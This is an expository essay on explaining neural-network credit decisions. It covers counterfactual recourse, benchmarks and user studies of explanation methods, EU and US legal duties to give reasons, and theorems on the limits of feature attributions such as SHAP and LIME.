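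The same thing can happen to the applicant at (1, 1). Suppose each 0.1 cut in this applicant's debt frees up money for monthly bills and so lowers missed payments by 0.05. Cutting debt by 0.4 would then take them to (0.6, 0.8), the counterfactual with the shortest straight-line distance, where the lender accepts. The applicant would only need to cut their debt, even though the counterfactual includes changes to both debt and missed payments.

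Advice based on a counterfactual can also understate the change a person needs to make. Ann, at (1, 0.5), scores 1.5, and she would get the loan if her debt fell to 0.75 and her missed payments stayed the same. Suppose she pays down the debt with money she needs for her bills, so that her missed payments rise by as much as her debt falls. She ends at (0.75, 0.75) with a score of 1.25, and the lender refuses her again. She would have to cut her debt by 0.5, twice as much as the counterfactual indicated. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example from farming. A model might predict a better rice harvest at a higher altitude, but a field 100 metres higher is also about 1°C colder, so moving there may not improve the prediction at all.

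Karimi and colleagues prove that making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work if and only if none of the changed features affects any other feature. People could try to hold the other features steady, but this may be difficult or impossible, and the usual distance measures don't include the effort required. The researchers therefore propose searching for the action that requires the least effort among those whose consequences lead to acceptance, instead of the nearest accepted input.

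This is a better definition of recourse, but it requires a causal model of the applicant's life. The 30 percent rule is a convenient assumption. An applicant who spends their whole raise would be $15,000 short at a salary of $85,000. The lender can't get the right causal model from the network's weights or from a theory of how networks train.

### When the lender replaces the model

Recourse takes time, and lenders update their models. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that existing methods tend to assume that the model stays fixed and that only the applicant's actions change anything. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), earlier researchers had found that counterfactuals may not transfer between equally good models and can become invalid when the data change.

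The last column of the table tests each counterfactual on max(0, d + 2m − 1), the equally accurate unit that came from another random seed. If the lender retrains and gets this unit, an applicant who halved their debt as told would score 1.5 and be refused again. The two nearest counterfactuals both fail, while the most distant one still works.

Both units accept (2/3, 2/3), which is the smallest total change that satisfies them both. The applicant would have to change their features by 0.67 in total instead of 0.5, but the larger change would give some protection against retraining. To give such advice, a lender could train several networks with different seeds and look for a change that all of them accept. A general theory of how far retraining moves a decision boundary could help the lender choose a safety margin, even if it couldn't identify the applicant's nearest counterfactual. The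 lender could also protect the applicant without these calculations by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### A benchmark of the methods

Furman and colleagues built CEL because earlier studies had used different data, models and definitions, so their results were hard to compare. It contains 14 methods and 18 datasets, including several on consumer credit. For classification, each method had to explain the predictions of a simple linear model and a small neural network. These are the main differences among methods that produce a separate counterfactual for each person:

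| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| CCHVAE | Almost always valid, plausible, fastest at 11.7 seconds on average | Larger changes than CADEX |
| PPCEF | Almost always valid, plausible | Larger changes than CADEX |
| CADEX | Smallest changes | Less plausible, and only moderately valid on data that include categories |
| DiCE | Fewest changed features | Less plausible |
| CEGP | Few changed features | Slowest, at 474 seconds on average |
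| SACE | Stays close to the real data | Much larger changes |

No method was best on every criterion, as the loan example would suggest. Newer methods weren't always better, either. For models that predict a number, Wachter and colleagues' 2017 approach was about as accurate as a later method designed for that task, produced more plausible results, and took 7.4 seconds instead of 69.5.

The benchmark also tested whether the same advice could work for a whole population. A method called AReS looks for a single fixed change that would reverse the decision for everyone, but on census data about income, it worked for only 17 percent of people. GLOBE-CE did much better by finding one direction of change for everyone and adjusting its size for each person. If these results carry over to lending, a bank could reasonably publish general advice such as "reduce your debt", but it would still need each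 applicant's data to calculate the amount.

Furman and colleagues didn't measure diversity or robustness to retraining. They list robustness as future work and point to RobustX, a separate library that covers it. A lender who picked the method that scored best on validity and proximity could therefore still give advice that fails when the model is next retrained.

### Do the criteria match what people want?

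Formal criteria would be most useful if they predicted which explanations people find good. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether they do by having 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about edible and poisonous mushrooms, levels of obesity, and heart disease. People answered five questions about each counterfactual they rated, including whether it was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers mostly rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score and compared it with seven automatic measures.

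Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with quality across all 85 counterfactuals. It compares the counterfactual's distance to the nearest cases of its new class with its distance to the nearest cases of any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in quality. All the other measures, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations weaker than 0.1.

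The averages don't show that some preferences were opposite for different subjects. People seemed to like small changes to few features when the subject was mushrooms, but preferred more comprehensive explanations for obesity. There was no clear pattern for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict people's ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven measures. On average, these models did worse than guessing the mean rating every time.

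With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations within each subject. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a measure would need a large correlation to replace human judgement, which seems fair. A bigger problem is that nobody was asking for advice on how to change a mushroom's smell, so the ratings may reveal little about what people would want from a lender. The study also used only one method to generate the counterfactuals.

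In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust. Complexity seemed to be independent of the other ratings, so more detailed explanations didn't necessarily satisfy people less.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) comes closer to the applicant's situation. Its 41 participants worked through realistic credit applications over two days, after a pilot study with 20 others. The paper argues that a model's designer and the person affected may disagree about how much effort a change takes, and it reports support for measuring effort differently for each person. For the applicant at (1, 1), halving the debt is the smallest total change. If this applicant finds debt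 three times as hard to reduce as missed payments, halving the debt takes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units of effort, while clearing the payment record takes 1. The best counterfactual is then a clean payment record, but the lender would have to ask the applicant to find this out.

### Do explanations help people understand a model?

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, therefore measured what 236 people could do with different explanations of a model that predicts house prices. Each person received one of four treatments:

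- no explanation;
- feature importance scores, a form of feature attribution;
- a point counterfactual, which gives one changed house that would have led to a different prediction;
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature.

For the applicant at (1, 1), a point counterfactual might be "a debt of 0.5", whereas an interval would be "any debt up to 0.5, if your missed payments stay as they are". The interval covers many more cases, so the applicant doesn't have to guess whether a lower debt would also be acceptable.

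In the first part of the experiment, participants saw a description of a house, the model's prediction and their group's type of explanation, then estimated the true price. The table gives the difference in error between each group and the people who got no explanation, in the units of the statistical model. Negative numbers mean smaller errors. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

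| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | Below 0.05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Röber and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call them clear evidence that intervals are superior. The estimates are consistent with all three types helping a little.

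The second part tested understanding more directly. Participants had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, without seeing its predictions or any explanations. None of the explanations from the first part made a significant difference. People may have used the intervals to judge how far to trust a prediction they were shown, without learning how the model would treat another house.

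In the third part, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's. Those who had received intervals chose the model's significantly more often than those with no explanation, but the effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so trusting the model was usually sensible. Trusting it wouldn't be sensible if it were wrong about a particular house. It also isn't clear that a refused applicant needs to trust the model more.

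Röber and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which point counterfactuals improved people's performance on a task, and others in which they didn't. People more consistently said that they found counterfactuals useful. Röber and colleagues' own experiment can't settle whether either counterfactuals or attributions help people contest a decision or obtain a different one, because no participant had been refused or had to act on the advice and apply again. An applicant can use a counterfactual without being able to predict the model's other decisions, so the failure in the second part doesn't rule out using counterfactuals for recourse. It is a more serious problem for the claim that counterfactuals help people understand the model.

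#### How rarely researchers ask people

Such experiments are unusual. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that only 7 percent of papers proposing counterfactual methods included any user evaluation. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) surveyed the whole field and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 253 of which had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7 percent of the total.

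That figure is probably too low. The search would miss any paper that included a user study but used none of the listed phrases in its abstract. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about one in five had evaluated their methods with users. They note that even if their own figure were ten times too small, only 7 percent of papers would have tested their methods on people.

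The quality of the tests is also a concern. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. So a lender who wants to know which kind of explanation would help its applicants has very little evidence, and might do better to run its own trial.

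### What European law requires

Lenders may have to explain their decisions even if researchers disagree on the best method. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that affect them significantly and rest solely on automated processing. For years, it was unclear what this phrase required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred the case said the information she received made her credit look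 very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An expert appointed by that court recommended that the agency give the customer the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended providing a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency's account was accurate.

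The Court of Justice instead held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But a company can't refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex, and people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest such decisions and can't do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for them.

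For the kind of profiling in this case, the Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion but says only that such information "could" be appropriate, so the judgment doesn't require counterfactuals or guarantee that one will always be enough.

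Under the judgment, a complete trace of a network's computation would be perfectly faithful but too detailed. A general account of how neural networks learn wouldn't be enough either, because the explanation has to cover what the company did with this person's data. For the lender's single unit, one sentence would probably be enough: "We double your debt, add your missed payments, and refuse anyone whose total is above 2." A deep network can't be described in one such sentence, and the Court didn't explain how faithful a simplified account has to be. But the words "actually applied" seem to count against a surrogate that reaches its answers differently from the model, at least if the company presents it as a description of the model.

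They are also a reason not to rely on a counterfactual alone. Suppose a lender adds 0.5 to the score of everyone from one district. An applicant from that district with d = 0.75 and m = 0.5 would score 1 without the surcharge and get the loan, but the surcharge raises the score to 1.5. The lender could truthfully reply, "We would have accepted you if your debt had been 0.5." This counterfactual meets the usual tests of validity, proximity and sparsity, but the applicant would never learn about the surcharge. Under the judgment, the lender should also have to make clear that it used the applicant's address.

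A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions made using the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

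Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It could therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the score's role in the decision, which no analysis of the network could provide because that role depends on what the loan officer did with the score.

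The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article will need to check which date applies to their case.

### What American law requires

American lenders have a narrower duty, which is to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. This duty dates from a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors it scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

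Under this rule, the lender with the district surcharge could not cite debt alone, because the surcharge was clearly a principal reason. Congress intended the law partly to reduce discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which works only if they state the real ones.

In other respects, an American notice contains less than a counterfactual. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "your debt is too high" can be enough, without any indication of what level would be acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the law's other purpose of helping people correct errors and improve their next application.

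Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. Besides the comparison with people at or just above the passing score, the commentary gives a comparison with the average of all applicants as an example. Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly across both scales:

| Comparison group | Average (d, m) | Extra risk from debt | Extra risk from missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
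| Applicants who only just pass | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Debt is clearly the main reason for refusing the applicant at (1, 1) when they are compared with all applicants, but debt and missed payments are equally important when they are compared with those who only just passed. If the notice had room for only one reason, the choice of comparison could determine whether the applicant is told about their missed payments.

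Lenders still had to send these notices in 2026, but they no longer had the regulator's guidance on how the duty applies to complex models. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders using complex algorithms had to give accurate reasons like everyone else. It withdrew that statement and a related one in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. A final rule in April 2026 removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to lending practices because of their discriminatory effects, but left the notice requirements in place. An American lender therefore still can't refuse to give reasons on the grounds that its network is too complicated.

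## What do theorems show about the limits of local explanations?

A lender can give an applicant accurate reasons for a refusal that still lead the applicant to a false conclusion. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that this risk exists without looking at the lender's network. Their theorems cover whole classes of models, so they are as general as a theory of deep learning, although few concern training. The theorems don't explain any particular refusal, but they limit what an applicant can safely infer from the lender's explanation.

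### Attributions that must add up

Consider two models with a single feature x:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The one-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1. SHAP and integrated gradients require attributions to add up to this change in output, so they give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If x is debt and the output is a risk score, paying off a tenth of the debt lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 under f but raises it to 1.08 under g.

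An applicant who sees the attribution of 1 therefore can't tell whether paying off a little debt would help. Suppose they answer "yes" with probability q. They are right with probability q if the model is f and with probability 1 − q if it is g. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any q, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves near an input. To prove this, they change a model's behaviour near the input, then adjust it farther away so that the total change from the baseline stays the same. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to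 several. The original and altered models behave differently near the input but have the same attributions, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the attributions alone.

The failure can also occur with ordinary functions, such as the models of the form axⁿ − x that Bilodeau and colleagues consider. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1. With n = 2 and a = 0.8, the attribution is −0.2 but the slope is 0.6, so anyone who reads the attribution as a direction gets the wrong direction. If a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the attribution and slope have opposite signs a quarter of the time for n = 2 and almost half the time for large n.

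The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't satisfy completeness, and the gradient at x = 1 distinguishes f from g. The attribution of 1 correctly measures the change from the baseline, but the applicant asked a different question.

Dropping the baseline wouldn't help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers attributions that add up to the output itself. If a lender gives everyone a score of 2, no feature affects the score, so every feature should get zero, but then the attributions can't add up to 2.

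### Recourse and robustness

Applicants want explanations that help them get a better decision, and many researchers also want similar applicants to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both properties for every model.

An attribution can be treated as a direction in which to move the input. A method is *recourse sensitive* if its attribution points towards a satisfactory result whenever the applicant can reach one by moving the input at most a distance δ. It is *robust* if its attribution is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump when the input changes slightly.

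Suppose a lender accepts an applicant only if x² is at least 1, and applicants can change x by up to 1.2:

- At x = −0.5, the applicant can reach −1 but not 1, so the attribution must be negative.
- At x = 0.5, the applicant can reach 1 but not −1, so it must be positive.
- A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can reach −1 or 1, and an attribution of zero points to neither.

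The theorem's assumptions are mild. The applicant's satisfaction must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and some change in output must be able to satisfy an applicant who isn't already satisfied. The permitted changes must also include a line longer than δ. The proof constructs a continuous model with the same kind of overlap along that line.

Every method therefore fails one of the two requirements for some model. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it sometimes fails to offer recourse. For x² it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, although moving either way would raise the output. Nearest counterfactuals offer recourse, so they sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. In the loan example, applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 would get opposite advice.

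In another example from the paper, a model accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, the maps from LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods were all flat, so they didn't show which part to darken.

Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, and suggest giving people a set of directions instead of one. They also prove that nearest counterfactuals satisfy both requirements if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The lender's original unit accepts everyone for whom 2d + m is at most 2. This region is convex, so nearest counterfactuals satisfy both requirements for its applicants. The inputs a deep network accepts may well not form a convex region.

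*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves that when the data don't show which way a causal link runs, there can be cases in which no action to change a decision is guaranteed to work under every possible causal graph, even though one works under some of them. For example, suppose a decision depends only on missed payments, and the applicant can act only on debt. Reducing debt could help if debt causes missed payments, but not if missed payments cause debt through late fees.

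### What a simple surrogate can match

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP compare outputs, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients compare slopes. Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't work this way.

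This leads to what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the class of simple models that can serve as explanations, and define

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve against f

However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This is because even the best simple model has an error of d(f, G) somewhere, so any other has an error at least that large at some input, and the second neighbourhood only has to contain that input. The result requires only that the error measure be zero exactly when the two models agree.

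For people with no missed payments, the lender's unit computes max(0, 2d − 1). The explanation 2d − 1 is exact for debts above 0.5 but off by 1 for someone with no debt. The straight line with the smallest maximum error over the whole scale is d − 0.25, which is off by 0.25 at debts of 0, 0.5 and 1, so every linear explanation of this model is off by at least 0.25 for somebody.

This theorem should worry applicants less than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can be far away, and someone with a debt of 1 who wants to know about a debt of 0.9 is unaffected. If the model is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem sets no limit. Han and colleagues use that case as a check, since a good explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. With continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad recover the weights, but LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight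 multiplied by the feature's value.

They also tested explanations of a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When they replaced unimportant features with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added random noise to those features, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The best method depended on the choice of neighbourhood, as it did with the infidelity measure.

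#### What LIME computes

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for LIME's coefficients on tables of numbers. This version of LIME divides each feature's range into bins, usually four, each with an equal share of the data. The surrogate's only input for each feature is whether the altered copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

One theorem about LIME assumes that the model is linear, that the altered copies of the applicant's data come from a normal distribution, and that LIME doesn't penalize complicated surrogates. As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficient for a feature approaches the difference between the model's average output for copies inside the applicant's bin and for copies outside it, with nearby copies counting more. This difference equals the feature's weight in the model times a factor that doesn't depend on the model,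 so the coefficient approaches zero for any feature the model ignores.

The factor can also be zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an applicant's value of 0.6 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674. If the user sets the bandwidth, which controls the size of LIME's neighbourhood, to about 0.88, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so LIME gives the feature a coefficient of zero however heavily the model relies on it. At a slightly smaller bandwidth, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the model's weight.

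This analysis measures the distance between the actual feature values, whereas LIME's standard software compares only the bins they fall into. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analyse the standard version and find that its explanations of linear models are proportional to the weights. LIME can still produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over image patches. General theory can therefore show that two methods with quite different justifications compute nearly the same thing.

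### When an explanation rules nothing out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction. The recipient's background knowledge is a class of models that might be in use. The prediction excludes some of these models, and the explanation may exclude more. The explanation is *informative* if, for some sample size, a random sample of other cases has a positive probability of being one where the explanation excludes a combination of predictions that was possible given the prediction alone.

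Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) learns that their score is 2 and its gradient is (2, 1). If they know that the model is linear, it must be 2d + m − 1, and they can calculate everyone else's score. But if they know only that it is differentiable, they have learned nothing about anyone else's score, because for any finite list of other applicants and any scores for them, there is a differentiable function that gives those scores and matches the score and gradient at (1, 1). The function only has to bend sharply in a tiny region around that point.

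Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, assuming that every part of the input space has some chance of containing a case:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Differentiable functions with limited gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP, with missing features drawn from all cases | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
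| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions |

The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP uses outputs from across the input space. But an applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give any predictions for a finite sample without changing either.

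Nearest counterfactuals do better because every closer input gets the original decision. Most software searches for a close counterfactual but can't guarantee that it has found the nearest. Collecting more gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals doesn't help either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

This definition is strict, which matters for recourse. A lender that says "we would accept you with a debt of 0.5" gives the applicant a useful fact about one input, but the definition treats it as uninformative because a random sample will almost never contain exactly that input. The definition also requires an explanation to rule out predictions with certainty, although most applicants could reasonably consider functions that bend wildly unlikely. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploration.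 They leave probabilistic versions of the definition to future work, and their theorems cover only tabular data.

The positive results suggest that a lender could supplement the gradient with a bound on how quickly it changes. Suppose the lender's network is smooth, and the lender can guarantee that the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then after a change of size r, the true score is within r²/2 of the gradient's estimate. If the applicant at (1, 1) cuts debt by 0.6, the estimate is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the error is at most 0.18. The score can't exceed 0.98, so the lender will accept them, which the gradient alone couldn't guarantee.

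### Rankings that depend on the seed

The theorems so far take the trained model as fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone retrains it. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of a model's features by overall importance can have all of these properties:

- it agrees with the model;
- it stays the same after retraining;
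- it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof needs only two good models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The lender's two units disagree in this way about debt and missed payments, so any fixed ranking contradicts one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean and also found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

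One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report ties. For the lender's two units, the average would give debt and missed payments equal importance. This fairly describes what the data support, but it is the wrong answer for an applicant asking why the unit in use refused them. The theorem concerns a model's overall ranking, and a person asking about one existing model may not need an answer that also holds after retraining.

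### Asking the model more questions

Running the model again gets around most of these limits, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend it. Trying x = 0.9, for example, distinguishes f from g. Repeated runs can answer a specific question, sometimes better than an elaborate attribution method. An applicant might want to know what share of similar applicants the lender would refuse. About 18,400 random runs are enough to estimate this to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of features.

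LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the input. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats these runs as a noisy communication channel. If an explanation contains more information than the channel can carry, no method can recover it reliably. For example, finding which 5 of 100 features matter means choosing among about 75 million possibilities, which takes about 26 bits of information. If each run provided at most 0.1 bits, finding them would require at least about 260 runs.

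Applicants usually can't run the lender's model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who instead pool people's decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent. It shows that this can take an enormous number of cases when there are many features, because each explanation covers such a small region. Suppose an explanation covers a tenth of each feature's range. With two features, that is a hundredth of the input space, but with ten it is one part in 10 billion. Even with a million other applicants spread evenly over that space, probably none would fall in the same region, so the auditors would have no other case to check the explanation against, and the lender could have made it up. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) also supports this result.

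Some practitioners think people take such limits too seriously. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a better reason to keep using them. They compare an explanation to a statistic, such as an average, which summarises something complicated and needs an interpretation. An average income can be accurate even though it omits the distribution, but reading it as what most people earn would be a mistake. The theorems precisely describe the same kind of mistake in reading attributions.

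### What each view can draw from the theorems

These theorems apply to single cases. An applicant with an attribution of 1 for debt can't conclude from it that paying off a little debt would help, and this follows without averaging over applicants. Theory can therefore establish which conclusions an explanation supports, and under what assumptions, even though it can't supply the explanation. People who think that general theory explains only averages can still accept all of these results, since none of them yields an applicant's score.

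The guarantee that a debt cut of 0.6 would be enough more directly supports the view that decisions follow from theory plus details. It is deduced from a general inequality, a limit on how fast one network's gradient changes, and one applicant's score and gradient. The negative results depend on the recipient not knowing the details, so they don't affect a lender that can inspect every weight. A better theory of training could also help by showing that trained networks are usually much smoother than their size allows. It would probably support conclusions that are very likely rather than certain, and Günther and colleagues' definition doesn't yet cover such conclusions.

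Supporters of local explanations take the theorems mostly as a reason to be specific. An attribution can be a good answer once the lender has stated the question, the baseline and the neighbourhood of inputs. Counterfactuals meet this standard rather well, because each one is at least a checkable fact about one input. But recourse is only one purpose of an explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value to people who want to contest a decision, for example because it was based on the default rate in the area where they live.

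*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that a method that uses only inputs and outputs can never certify that a model's procedure is fair, because it can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same outputs. This further limit is a good reason to look inside the particular model, but it doesn't guarantee that tracing will succeed, and the theorems about informative explanations don't cover attribution graphs.

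Supporters of Rudin's position can cite the positive results, since several explanation methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple. However, a model can be simple enough for the theorems to apply and still be too complicated for a person to read. For example, a decision tree limited to a depth of 20 can have more than a million leaves.
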